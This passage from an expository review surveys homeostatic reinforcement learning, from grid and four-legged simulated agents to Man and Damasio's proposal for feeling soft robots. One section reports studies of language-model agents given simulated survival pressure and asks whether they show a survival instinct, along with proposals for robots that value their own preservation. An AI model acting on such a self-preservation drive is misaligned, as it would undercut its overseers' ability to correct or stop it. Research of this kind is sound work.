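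He tested the reward on a three-by-three grid with one food object and one poisonous object. The agent had a battery that held up to 100 units, lost one at each step and gained five from food. Eating the poison halved its chance of surviving the step. At first the agent did not know which object was which. An agent that acted at random lasted no more than about 25 steps. Trained agents survived much longer, kept the battery near 60 units, and typically ate no poison.

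The result shows that a reward with no positive values can teach an agent to feed itself, but Yoshida chose the survival probabilities by hand. The battery's contribution to p was set at e^(−(E − 60)²/1000), where E is the charge, so an agent with a full battery has only a 20 per cent chance of surviving the next step, the same as one with 20 units left. The logarithm of this formula is −(E − 60)²/1000, which penalises the squared distance from a set point of 60, so the reward is a full-drive penalty, −D, derived in a different way.

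It also has the weakness of −D when death ends the episode. Yoshida's derivation adds up the logarithms of the survival probabilities over a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent would have lived to take them, but in his experiment the episode stopped at death. Suppose an agent faces three steps with a one-in-ten chance of surviving each, and can first eat poison that it has a one-in-two chance of surviving. Ignoring discounting, the full sum is −6.91 without the poison and −7.60 with it, so the agent should leave the poison alone. If rewards stop at death, the agent will probably not live to incur the second and third penalties, and its expected score is only −2.56. Eating the poison raises that to −0.69 plus half of −2.56, or −1.97, even though it halves the agent's chance of survival. Yoshida's trained agents avoided poison, perhaps because food was never more than a few squares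 away and they faced no such stretch of danger.

Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, redefined the purpose of Ashby's homeostat as the same objective. He argued that the original machine could not be scaled up because it searched its settings at random, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can learn to survive even in environments it perceives through images.

Another approach defines the agent's estimate of value as a probability of survival. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) does this for medical decisions. The value of a treatment is the probability that the patient survives intensive care if the doctors start with that treatment and follow a given policy afterwards. Death has a value of zero, the lowest possible, so the agent can never gain by ending an episode early. In the poison example,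 the values would be 0.001 without the poison and 0.0005 with it, which correctly ranks avoiding the poison higher. But the method needs a natural end point, such as discharge from intensive care. Over an endless life, any constant risk of death reduces the probability of surviving forever to zero, so careful and reckless policies would score the same.

Survival data could also determine the shape of the drive function. According to Yoshida and colleagues, Hulme, Morville and Gutkin argued in 2019 that the function's properties are compatible with survival-probability curves from ecology. Fitting the drive to such curves would replace hand-picked exponents with a measurement of how dangerous each internal state is. The designer would still have to decide whether to base reward on the drive itself or on its change, and what happens when the agent dies.

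### Avoiding extremes without dying

An animal has only one life in which to learn, and it cannot recover from some states. Keramati and Gutkin give the example of body temperature, which cannot return to normal once it has passed 45 °C. In their simulation, 100,000 agents started 30 units from the set point and none went past 61. They offer this as evidence that trial and error can keep an animal away from such states.

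Their explanation begins with an agent that has no preferences and moves at random. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking ten outward steps in a row, so it usually turns back early, before punishment has taught it to. Learning clearly made a difference, since agents that took 1,500 random steps without learning would typically end about 39 units from where they started, and the farthest of 100,000 would end well over 100 units away.

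Agents in the model cannot die. The agent that reached 61 carried on, but it would have died if the model had a viability limit at 60. With a limit at 35, about 1,560 of the 100,000 agents would have crossed it in their first six steps, because each had a 1 in 64 chance of moving outwards six times in a row. The simulation shows that deviations stay bounded, but the bound depends on the starting point, the size of the steps and luck, and is unrelated to the level at which an agent would die.

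The agent can also reverse every step it takes. Keramati and Gutkin found the same avoidance of extremes when they changed the discount factor, even at γ = 1, where staying near the set point gives no advantage. This suggests that the agents stayed close because moving away was punished immediately and could be reversed, and that the theorem about optimal policies explains little of their behavior.

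Yoshida's grid agents could learn from fatal mistakes because their table of learned values carried over after each death, when a new episode began with the battery at 60 units. This works in a simulator, but a physical robot that falls off a cliff may not be able to start another episode.

### Damage that makes regulation harder

In many simulations, an agent's energy level has no effect on how well it moves, sees or chooses until the energy runs out and the episode ends. Yoshida and Man use the word "vulnerability" for a different arrangement, in which "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart" because the agent's internal state affects its ability to regulate that state.

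The toy animal on five squares shows the difference. Suppose it stands on the first square with eight units of energy, and the food is four steps away on the fifth. If energy is only a counter, the animal arrives with four units left. But suppose a weak battery also weakens the motors, so that below 20 units each attempted step fails half the time and still uses a unit. The animal must then succeed four times in its first seven attempts to have a unit left when it starts to eat, and the chance of that is exactly one half.

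The drive is the same in both versions because the store is 62 units below its set point in each, and the reward formula can stay the same too. But the state has a lower value for the vulnerable animal because fewer of its possible futures lead back to the set point. An animal whose learning algorithm estimates these values correctly would go to the food sooner and keep a larger reserve.

Yoshida and Man describe homeostatic reinforcement learning as giving the agent a vulnerable body, but not all their simulations do this. In one, an agent on a row of five squares loses 0.003 units of energy per step and gains 0.1 from a meal. Its set point is 0, and the episode ends if either its energy or its partner's leaves the range from −1 to 1. Until then, the agent's energy level has no effect on what it can do, so the level is a counter rather than a vulnerable body.

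Their two-dimensional field comes closer to the definition. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 can no longer move, and the episode ends if either agent falls below −1. Each loses 0.001 units per step, so its partner has about 300 steps to bring food to a stranded agent. While both agents can move, each also has a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7. But even here, an agent loses its ability to move all at once. At −0.69 it moves as well as it does at its set point, whereas a weakening battery would slow it down gradually.

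A designer can also make damage a regulated variable. EVAAA, a virtual survival benchmark described in AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, does this alongside satiation, hydration and body temperature. Damage then lowers the agent's reward, but the agent becomes vulnerable only if damage also impairs its ability to keep the variables in range. Even then, whether it has something at stake is a philosophical question.

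*Reward is not necessary* proposes an agent that has no reward and instead selects goals that increase its empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence what happens next. The agent avoids internal death states because they would undermine its future control of its body and surroundings. Damage makes a state worse to the extent that it leaves the agent with fewer effective actions, and death is the extreme case, in which no action makes any difference.

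## What trained homeostatic agents and robots have done

Researchers have trained homeostatic agents to gather food on a grid, to walk towards it on four legs, and to find it again after it moves. The researchers always chose the regulated variables and their set points themselves. They rarely checked whether homeostatic reward worked better than an ordinary reward for the same task.

### Early robots with drives

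In Konidaris and Barto's 2006 system, each drive ranged from 0 (total dissatisfaction) to 1 (total satiation). Laurencon and colleagues describe the reward as a sum of these drives, each weighted by its priority. The weighting varied over time and gave more weight to resources that were hard to reach. At every move, the agent also received a constant penalty for each drive whose resource it did not consume. It learned by SARSA, which updates the estimated value of an action using the reward that follows and the estimated value of the next action.

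If food is two steps away and water is forty, an agent that treats both needs alike may leave the trip for water too late. Assigning priorities to the needs solves this problem, but Laurencon and colleagues left priorities out of their model, partly because an agent can learn how much of each resource there is by exploring. This keeps the designer's knowledge out of the reward, but the agent may have to run short of water several times to learn something the designer could have built in.

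Social robots have used a cruder scheme. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes several whose goal was to keep their "well-being" as high as possible. Each drive had an activation level. Below that level, the drive produced no motivation. Otherwise, the motivation was the drive's value plus a term for external circumstances. With an activation level of 10, a hunger of 9 would produce no motivation, but a hunger of 10 would count in full.

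In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024), researchers gave the robot Reachy three needs: thirst, hunger and curiosity. The need furthest from its set point determined which babbling sound the robot made. A person had to learn by trial and error whether each sound called for a drink, a cookie or a teddy bear, and the robot responded to correct choices with a different gesture for each need. Reachy's hunger was a number in a program and didn't measure its battery charge.

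### Learning to walk in order to eat

Engineers usually train simulated robots to walk by rewarding forward movement. A homeostatic agent gets no such reward, but it has to learn to move because its energy keeps falling and its food is elsewhere. Yoshida, Daikoku, Nagai and Kuniyoshi demonstrated this in 2024 in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*. According to the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, the simulated agents learned whole-body movement as a side effect of controlling their internal states, and the method also worked with images as input.

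Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) pointed out in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* that earlier homeostatic agents had faced only small problems. The new agents used deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of values with a neural network because a table can't list every position of every joint.

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorized joints. It lived in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls, each colour supplying a different imaginary nutrient. Both nutrients had a set point of 0. The animal lost 0.00015 units of each nutrient per step, which lasted a twentieth of a second, and one ball restored 0.1 units of one nutrient, enough for about 33 seconds. The episode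 ended if either level left the range from −1 to 1, so an animal that started at its set points and never ate would last about five and a half minutes.

The network that controlled the animal received 69 numbers: 27 about its posture and joints, 40 about the distance to food in different directions, and two for its nutrient levels. It learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Training took 500 rounds of up to 300,000 time steps each, or up to 87 days of simulated time.

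The reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the set points, minus penalties for tilting the torso and using the motors. The team added these penalties to make training easier. They are small, but so is the penalty for hunger at any one step. If the angles are in radians, a tilt of one radian subtracts 0.005 per step, while the steady loss of a nutrient already 0.2 below its set point subtracts 0.006. The animal learned to walk without any reward for walking, but the tilt penalty helped it stay upright.

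The team then froze the network and changed the food. Every ball now held the same mixture, with between 20 and 80 per cent red nutrient, so the animal couldn't correct an imbalance by choosing a colour. Biologists have described three ways real animals compromise in this situation. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of each nutrient, and its only food contains three units of red for every unit of blue.

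- Under the "closest distance" rule, it stops at 12 red and 4 blue, the nearest it can get to its target on this diet.
- Under "equal distance", it stops at 15 red and 5 blue, where the excess of one equals the shortage of the other.
- Under "no interaction", it eats until it has enough blue, and ends up with 30 red and 10 blue.

The team produced all three patterns, which biologists have observed in locusts, by giving the simulated animals different metabolisms. In the equal-distance animals, an excess of one nutrient automatically made up for a shortage of the other. In the no-interaction animals, the red level stayed constant whatever they ate, so they only had to regulate blue. Each of these metabolisms comes very close to specifying the pattern it produced. The closest-distance pattern would also be expected, because the drive is itself a squared distance, although the animals still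 had to learn to find food and walk to it.

A designer can also shift the compromise by changing the weights in the drive. When the team raised the weight of blue from 1 to 16 times that of red, the closest-distance animals moved towards the no-interaction pattern. This result can help predict a robot's long-run habits from its reward.

On diets rich in red, the closest-distance animals overshot the expected amount of red. According to the team, animals short of blue kept walking to blue balls, which had corrected the shortage during training but now contained mostly red. Learning was switched off, so the network could not revise what it had learned about which balls to approach when a level was low. The reported averages cover only the animals that survived the 8,000-step test, so they leave out the worst regulators.

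Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi moved from simulation to a physical robot in a 2024 preprint, *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues cites it as showing that homeostatic reinforcement learning is a robust source of motivation in real-world systems. Independent replication would be useful, because Yoshida is the first author of both papers and the preprint had not been peer reviewed when the nutrition team cited it. Physical robots are an important test because their parts wear out in ways simulators tend to omit.

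### One learner for each need

All these agents combine their needs into one drive and learn from one reward. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares such an agent with one divided into four learners, each rewarded for a single need. Each learner estimates the value of every move, and the agent takes the move with the highest total across learners. For example, if the food learner gives left 5 and right 1, and the water learner gives left 0 and right 3, the totals are 5 and 4, so the agent goes left. Once it has eaten a little, the food learner's value for left might fall to 2, and the agent turns right.

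The team placed both agents on a grid with a different resource concentrated in each of four places. Each agent could see its own square and the eight around it, along with its four internal levels. The levels started at 0.5, had set points of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. Each agent had a single run of 30,000 steps and had to learn while its levels were falling, although a low level never ended the run.

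Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and used deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the value of each action. The team set the discount factor for both agents to 0.5, the value that worked best for the undivided agent, which should have given that agent an advantage. This setting also made both agents very short-sighted, since a reward ten steps ahead counted for only about a thousandth of its size.

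The agents differed most clearly in how much random exploration they needed. A learner normally has to make random moves at first, or it may settle on the first acceptable habit it finds. The undivided agent improved as the team lengthened this random phase, up to 10,000 steps. The divided agent did as well as the best undivided ones, or better, with a random phase of a single step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one need also produces exploration that is useful for the others. When thirst leads the agent to water, the food learner also gets experience of squares that it would never have selected.

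They also tested how the agents coped with a sudden change by fixing one internal level at 20 halfway through the run, far above its set point and outside the range the networks had encountered. The divided agent kept its other three levels steady, but the undivided agent's other levels drifted and did not clearly recover.

Part of this second result may come from the reward formula rather than from dividing the agent. The undivided agent's drive was the square root of the summed fourth powers of its deviations, so a large deviation in one level shrank the reward for correcting another. A level stuck at 20 is 15 units from its set point, which gives a drive of 225. If another level is one unit short, the drive rises to 225.002, so correcting that shortage earns a reward of only about 0.002. With all other levels at their set points, the same correction would earn 1. Each of the divided agent's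 learners had its own drive, so the water learner still received the full reward of 1 for this improvement. A fairer test of how much separate learners help would reward the undivided agent with the sum of the four separate rewards.

In 2023 the same four researchers published a larger study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, which simulated agents in a variety of environments. They again found that using a separate subagent for each need satisfied the agent's overall needs better than using a single learner. All of these agents learned from homeostatic reward, so the comparison is only about how to organize a homeostatic agent.

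### Continuous time and fatigue

Keramati and Gutkin's theory discounts by the number of actions, so a long sleep and a single stride delay the next reward by the same amount. Laurencon and colleagues replaced this in 2021 with discounting by elapsed time, and showed that the equivalence between reward and stability still holds. Let D be the present drive and J the discounted drive over the rest of the agent's life, which is now an integral. Then

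total discounted reward = D + (ln γ) × J

Since γ is below 1, ln γ is negative, so the agent that collects the most reward has the smallest J. In the discrete-time version, the multiplier was −(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, that is −0.1 and ln γ is about −0.105, so the two multipliers are nearly equal.

*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on an agent in a square field with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. The agent could walk, run, consume a resource or sleep. Muscle fatigue stopped it first from running and then from walking, and after too long awake it could only sleep. Fatigue limited its actions but was not a regulated variable, because the drive depended only on the two resources.

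Ordinary Q-learning works poorly when time steps are very short, because one brief action makes almost no difference to the long-run total. The agent therefore used two neural networks, one to predict how its internal and external state would change and one to estimate J. It usually took the action with the best predicted result and sometimes acted at random.

At first both resource levels fell below zero. Many other agents in this field would have died at that point, but this simulation continued. In the run of 6,000 iterations, the first resource began to reach its set point, and in the run of 8,000, the second approached its set point. By 14,000 iterations the agent's behaviour had levelled off, and it walked directly to a resource when that resource ran low. The designers had given the agent the drive function and a ready-made action for going to a resource. They described the work as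 a proof of concept and did not compare the agent with another kind.

*Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis* presents another continuous model of the rats that learned to warm themselves before an injection of ethanol. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent could only choose whether to respond, but this model adjusts the response from trial to trial. It also has a separate inhibitory mechanism for when the cue no longer predicts the drug. The model reproduced the gradual growth of tolerance and the animals' rapid relearning after the response had died out. The inhibitory mechanism was added because earlier models could not explain such extinction, so this agreement with the data is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

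### When the food moves

Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested whether a homeostatic agent could adapt to a changing environment. At each step the agent rested or tried one of three places, only one of which held food. Choosing the right place produced food nine times out of ten, and the food had a 1 in 100 chance of moving at each step. The agent lost 0.05 units of energy per step and gained 0.12 from a meal. Its energy set point was 0, and it died if its energy left the range from −1 to 1. Starting from the set point, it could survive about 20 steps without food, and it needed a meal every 2.4 steps on average to keep its energy steady.

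An agent that received only its current energy level could not survive for long. It lived only while the food stayed in one place. The successful version also received its own previous action and had a recurrent layer, a part of the network that carries information from one step to the next. This let it detect when its energy had fallen after it tried a place, and look elsewhere. Yoshida froze the network during these tests, so the agent adapted through its memory, without further training.

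The agent did better still when it received its last four energy readings instead of one, but a conventional agent that received its last reward directly as an input did best. Homeostatic reward is the change in drive between two steps, so successive energy readings contain the same information, but the network has to learn to extract it. Yoshida trained all the versions on the same reward, which was not enough by itself to keep an agent alive. The differences between them came from what each agent could observe and remember.

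A small change in the set point can also produce a large change in behaviour. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) studied optimal strategies for keeping internal variables stable and found sudden transitions from one behaviour to another as the set point moved, even though the environment stayed the same.

*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* concludes that artificial agents learning solely from bodily information and motivation can keep acquiring new skills in their environment, as animals do.

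### Comparisons with ordinary reward

Researchers have seldom compared homeostatic reward with an ordinary one. The nutrition team, Dulberg's team and Laurencon's team did not train an agent on an ordinary reward for the same task. Laurencon and colleagues report that, in 2021 work by Yoshida and colleagues, a simple reward for capturing food did not lead to homeostatic behaviour.

This is unsurprising, because such a reward gives an agent no reason to stop eating, and in many of these simulations too much food is as fatal as too little. A competent engineer who wanted a robot to keep its battery near 70 per cent would not reward it for every minute on the charger. It would be more useful to compare homeostatic reward with a reward tuned for the task, such as a point for every step within a safe range. Agents might still learn faster with homeostatic reward, because it gives feedback on each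 small improvement. It might also need less tuning when there are many needs, but nobody has shown this with the agents described here.

A working robot would usually need a reward for its task as well as a homeostatic one. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes subtracting a homeostatic cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the task reward. If cleaning a room earns 10 and raises the homeostatic cost by 4, the net reward for cleaning is 6 when λ is 1 and −2 when λ is 3. The designer has to choose λ, so the robot's behaviour still depends on the designer's judgement about priorities, much as it did with Konidaris and Barto's coefficients. The framework also lets internal variables influence the policy directly, not just through reward.

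All of this work is very small in scale. Dulberg's networks had about a million parameters, whereas the largest language models with published sizes have around a trillion. The tasks differ even more. Most of these agents regulate between one and four variables in a world with a few kinds of food, while frontier systems write software and carry out long tasks on computers. The experiments are evidence that homeostatic reward can train a small network to regulate itself. It is still unknown whether it would have the same effect on a system with far more ways to change its own readings.

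### Networks that depend on their own performance

In most of these agents, the decision-making network works equally well however hungry the agent is. Man, Damasio and the computer scientist Hartmut Neven changed this in *Need is All You Need* (2022). Their network classified images of handwritten digits or clothes, and those images could raise or lower its learning rate, the size of the adjustments a network makes when it learns. The network was therefore vulnerable in the sense used earlier, and recognizing images correctly helped it regulate its ability to learn.

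They tested the network on a task in which the correct labels kept changing, so it had to replace old associations with new ones. The homeostatic design helped it adapt, most of all when the labels changed fastest, even though the design also lets the network damage itself. But a programmer could also make the learning rate respond directly to recent mistakes, without any internal need. Showing that the need itself helps would require comparing the network with a conventional one whose learning rate adapts equally well.

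### Language models with simulated needs

Since 2025, several teams have given simulated needs to agents built on large language models. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed models including GPT-4.1 on a grid with scattered energy sources. Moving used two units of energy, staying still used one, and reproducing required 150. An agent whose energy reached zero died and disappeared from the simulation. The instructions described the environment and the available actions but did not tell the agents to survive.

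These language-model agents are not homeostatic in the sense used so far, because they have no set point and the energy level doesn't train them. A model receives the level as text and chooses an action using what it learned before the simulation began. If it heads for food when its energy is low, it may be continuing a familiar kind of story about hunger. *The Energy Society* (2026), which also simulates language-model agents under survival pressure, notes that such models encode a wide range of human behaviour from their training data.

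The wording of a prompt can account for even more of an agent's behaviour. The agents in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) had simulated hormone levels, and when one passed a threshold, the program added a description of the agent's inner state to the prompt. For high cortisol, the description included the sentence "I have an impulse to rectify my mistake", so a model that then made amends had been given a strong hint to do so.

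Researchers could help separate the effect of the words from the effect of the rules by keeping every number in the energy simulation the same but replacing "energy" and "death" with invented words that have no associations. An agent that still protected its supply would have to be reasoning from the rules. If it stopped, it would have been relying on what people have written about starving.

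## The proposal for soft robots that feel

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, propose robots with soft, easily damaged bodies. Such a robot would monitor its own condition and act to preserve it, and they expect that it could have an equivalent of feeling as a result. This would go further than existing homeostatic agents, whose behavior can be explained by a drive function, a learning algorithm and a source of food, without reference to feeling.

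### From self-preservation to feeling

Man and Damasio begin with the usual definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. A chess program pursues a goal its programmer chose, whereas an organism has its own goal of staying alive and pursues many of its other goals because they serve this one.

In animals with minds, they continue, feelings are the mental expression of the body's condition, and they steer behaviour. Hunger makes an animal look for food, and satiety makes it stop. To have a counterpart to feelings, a machine would need a body that can deteriorate and a way to represent the state of that body together with the state of its surroundings. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains their reasoning that a robot has no need to look after itself, and no use for feelings, because people normally keep its wires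 connected and its temperature comfortable.

Man and Damasio propose using deep learning to represent how events outside a robot relate to events inside it. A neural network can learn which lip movements go with which speech sounds because the two occur together. In the same way, a robot might learn to associate the sight of a thorn bush with a tear in its skin. Man and Damasio hope that a robot concerned with its own survival would then find solutions that nobody had programmed.

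The argument's weakest step is from representing a bodily state to feeling it. Man and Damasio write that designers have not made today's robots represent their internal state in a way that would allow them "to experience that state in a mental space". But the simulated four-legged animal in the nutrition study already received its two nutrient levels and its distances to food as inputs, and it learned to act on both. Either that animal had an equivalent of feeling, which few people would accept, or a robot has to represent its state in some special way that makes experience possible. The argument is incomplete without an explanation of what that way is.

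The proposal also conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a robot could have an internal signal that functions like a feeling, tracking whether the body is getting better or worse and guiding choice and learning accordingly. An engineer can test this by scrambling the signal and seeing which behaviour breaks down, or by exposing the robot to a kind of damage it has never encountered. Homeostatic agents already have a simple version of such a signal. The second claim is that such a robot would perform better than an ordinary one, which requires a fair comparison between the two. The third and boldest claim is that the robot would feel something, which none of these experiments would show.

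Man and Damasio's wording shifts between these claims. In their abstract, they promise "equivalents to feeling", which could mean only a signal that serves the same function as feeling. But when they argue that such robots would treat people well, they assume "a robot already capable of genuine feeling".

### Why the body should be soft

A steel arm withstands most everyday knocks, and Science News gives mosquito bites and paper cuts as examples of what a metal robot can withstand. A soft body gives way under much smaller forces, anywhere on its surface. If sensors run throughout the material, the robot can detect a small cut and register it as minor, long before it stops working.

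Man and Damasio cite several materials that could make this possible. One is a skin that Eric Markvicka and colleagues made in 2019 by embedding tiny droplets of liquid metal in soft, insulating rubber. A puncture bursts nearby droplets, the metal runs together into a conducting path, and a circuit detects where the path has formed. Another is a jelly-like electronic skin that Yue Cao and colleagues developed for use in water. It conducts electricity, stretches, and closes its own cuts whether wet or dry.

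Engineers have since made more capable versions. In 2025 David Hardman, Thomas George Thuruthel and Fumiya Iida cast the skin of a robot hand from a single piece of conductive gel, with 32 electrodes at the wrist. The whole skin works as a sensor, and a trained model uses the electrical readings to distinguish touch, heat and cuts. In the same year Markvicka, Ethan Krings and Patrick McManigal presented an artificial muscle that repairs its own punctures. Liquid metal again forms a conducting path at the puncture. The controller sends more current along the path, which heats up and melts the surrounding plastic until the hole seals. A further surge of current breaks up the path so that the muscle can detect new damage.

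Self-repair matters because a homeostatic agent can only regulate something that it can restore. Suppose the regulated variable is damage, its set point is zero, and drive is the square of the damage. A puncture that raises damage from 0 to 2 gives a reward of −4. If nothing can lower the damage, the robot can learn to avoid thorns, but resting after a puncture brings no reward. If an hour of rest lets the material heal, lowering damage from 2 to 1, it gives a reward of 3, so the robot can learn to look after an injury.

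In the 2025 muscle, though, repair is a reflex. A puncture closes a circuit, which triggers heating, much as a thermostat turns on a heater when the temperature falls. The muscle doesn't learn from the injury or weigh it against another need. A designer could pass the damage signal to a homeostatic agent that controls the whole robot, and the agent might then choose between finishing a task and stopping to heal.

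Such an agent would not strictly need a soft body. A rigid robot's motors also warm up gradually, its bearings wear, and its batteries lose capacity, and an engineer could cover its steel arm with strain gauges. Softness is useful for engineering because it makes graded damage and dense sensing easier to obtain. It is a reason to expect feeling only if the material itself makes a difference, and Damasio increasingly thinks it does.

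### Does having needs improve performance?

The most direct test of the claim about performance used the image-classifying network described earlier rather than a robot. Man, Damasio and Neven let the network regulate its own learning rate. They complain that in earlier designs with homeostatic features, a system only had to keep some arbitrary value in range, and its ability to operate did not depend on whether it succeeded.

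After every 100 images, their network classified an image and could then "ingest" or reject it. With handwritten digits, ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the learning rate by a fixed step, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raised it. To decide, the program trained two copies of the network on the last 100 images, one at the new rate and one at the old, and used the rate that gave the more accurate copy.

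Man and colleagues compared this network with one whose learning rate never changed and one whose rate wandered at random. The constant-rate network did best when the labels stayed the same, but the homeostatic network was only slightly worse, and this remained true up to about ten label swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance level, while the homeostatic one kept improving. However, the homeostatic network was slow to lower its learning rate after a turbulent period, which may have hurt its accuracy in the calm period that followed.

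Need or vulnerability probably did not produce this advantage. Man and colleagues say that a network that misidentifies a digit can mispredict the digit's effect on itself and so make a harmful choice. In their published pseudocode, however, the learning rate moves in the direction the network predicted, whatever the digit really is. If the network mistakes a 9 for a 4, the program tests a lower rate and adopts it only if the copy trained at that rate does better, so the mistake itself carries no penalty. If the full program works the same way, the benefit comes from regularly trying out a different learning rate.

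Man and colleagues did not test their network against Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the learning rate automatically. Soft robots again lack a comparison between a homeostatic controller and one trained on a well-tuned task reward. Both controllers would need the same body and sensors.

### Damasio's theory of feeling

Judging whether such a robot would feel anything requires a theory of feeling. Damasio has worked on his for more than thirty years, and he distinguishes feeling from sensing. A bacterium detects chemicals and responds intelligently, but Damasio and Damasio (2024) argue in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* that it doesn't know it is doing so, because it has no nervous system to represent its own condition. By this standard, the self-healing muscle is closer to a bacterium than to an animal in pain.

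An animal with a nervous system can map its own interior, and Damasio thinks consciousness begins with that map. According to *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a review of one of his books, he classes hunger, thirst, pain, pleasure and tiredness as "primordial" feelings and holds that emotions such as anger and fear evolved later. Damasio told Nautilus, in *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), that all mammals and birds are conscious, as are fish and probably most reptiles.

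His main evidence comes from brain injuries. Large injuries to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can take away language, memory or sight, and can impair consciousness. Certain injuries to the brainstem, where signals from the heart, lungs and gut first arrive, abolish consciousness completely. This is good evidence that human consciousness needs the brainstem, but weaker evidence that consciousness consists of bodily feeling, because the brainstem also controls waking and sleeping. Damage there might cut off something else that the rest of the brain needs to produce experience.

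Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, try to identify what is special about the nerves involved. The nerve fibres used in seeing, moving and reasoning are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that lets them send fast, all-or-nothing pulses and shields them from the surrounding chemistry. Many of the fibres that monitor the body's interior have little or no myelin. In mammals this is true of the vagus nerve, which runs between the brainstem and most of the internal organs. About four-fifths of its fibres carry signals towards the brain, and about four-fifths have no myelin.

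Chemicals released by nearby tissue can therefore act directly along these fibres and alter their signals by degrees. Some brain regions connected to them also lack the barrier that normally separates blood from brain tissue. One such region, the area postrema, detects toxins in the blood and can trigger vomiting. Singer and Damasio write that the body and nervous system "comingle" here and that this continuous, analogue exchange gives rise to feeling. Neighbouring fibres may also influence each other through their electric fields, though Singer and Damasio acknowledge that nobody has confirmed this in the system that monitors the body.

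Damasio and Damasio add that the nervous system lies wholly inside the body it monitors, so it can change what it senses. When an injury causes pain, the nervous system can release chemicals that reduce the pain, but it cannot act in this way on a tree that it sees.

This later theory makes the 2019 proposal harder to carry out. In an ordinary soft robot, a sensor turns a tear into a number and sends it by wire to a processor that the tear does not directly affect. In Singer and Damasio's terms, that wiring resembles the insulated nerves used for sight and reasoning. They conclude that contemporary AI is poorly suited to modelling the processes behind feeling, and they are more interested in analogue hardware, including electronic components that retain a trace of earlier signals.

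Damasio still takes the idea of feeling machines seriously. He told Nautilus that a vulnerable body could make an AI conscious, but that its consciousness would differ from ours. He added that an animal grows, declines and dies, whereas a robot works the same way each time somebody turns it on. When asked, he agreed that engineers could program a robot to decay. David Eagleman, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, reports that Damasio's latest book calls machines with vulnerability, self-concern and slow analogue processes "enticing".

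It is still unclear why analogue signals should feel like anything. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. The strip responds continuously, and the material itself is the sensor, yet few people would say that it feels the heat. Damasio could answer that the strip has no nervous system and makes no map of itself. If that is the reason, the map matters at least as much as the chemistry, and a digital computer can make maps. Eagleman (2026), reviewing the book in *'I feel, therefore I am'*, writes more generally that at the decisive point in the argument, "feeling" risks becoming another name for the thing that needs explaining.

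Singer and Damasio also argue from function that hunger has to be conscious, because a feeling that the organism did not know about could not guide its behaviour. Homeostatic agents count against this, because an agent can use a number that nobody thinks is conscious to learn to find food, balance two nutrients and prepare for cold. Singer and Damasio could reply that animals manage far more needs in far less predictable surroundings, and that feeling becomes necessary at that level. They would then have to find a task that an animal can do with feeling but no machine can learn without it.

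Experiments on people could test part of the theory. If a drug blocked the direct chemical influence on vagal fibres but left their ordinary impulses intact, Singer and Damasio should expect nausea or breathlessness to feel different. If people's reports did not change, the comingling would look less important.

### Need, life or organization

Yoshida and colleagues name Damasio, Mark Solms and Anil Seth as neuroscientists who have discussed hypothetical robots of this kind. All three tie feeling to the regulation of the body, but they disagree about what a machine would need in order to feel.

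Solms, a South African neuropsychologist, credits Damasio with the idea that pleasant and unpleasant feelings register whether an animal's chances of survival are improving or getting worse. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, he offers an answer to the question Eagleman raises. Much of the brain's visual processing goes on "in the dark", without any experience, so it makes sense to ask why not all of it does. Solms says the same question makes no sense for feeling, because an unfelt feeling is a contradiction.

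Solms's argument is hard to deny as a point about the word "feeling", but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular robot has feelings. Suppose a robot's program registers an energy level of 20 and sends the robot to its charger. The argument implies that this state is a feeling if and only if the robot experiences it, but it doesn't help us find out whether the robot does.

Solms makes a more useful argument in his book *The Hidden Spring* (2021). An animal cannot make up for a lack of water by sleeping more, so its brain has to track its needs separately and decide which comes first. He suggests that this is why feelings differ in quality, and that an animal relies on them to decide what to do in unfamiliar situations where its habits fail. On this account, most homeostatic agents are poor candidates for feeling because they add all their needs into a single drive. An agent with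 a separate learner for each need, like the one Dulberg and colleagues built, is a better candidate. Solms proposes building an artificial agent along these lines. He doesn't require it to be alive or soft, as long as it registers needs in the right way.

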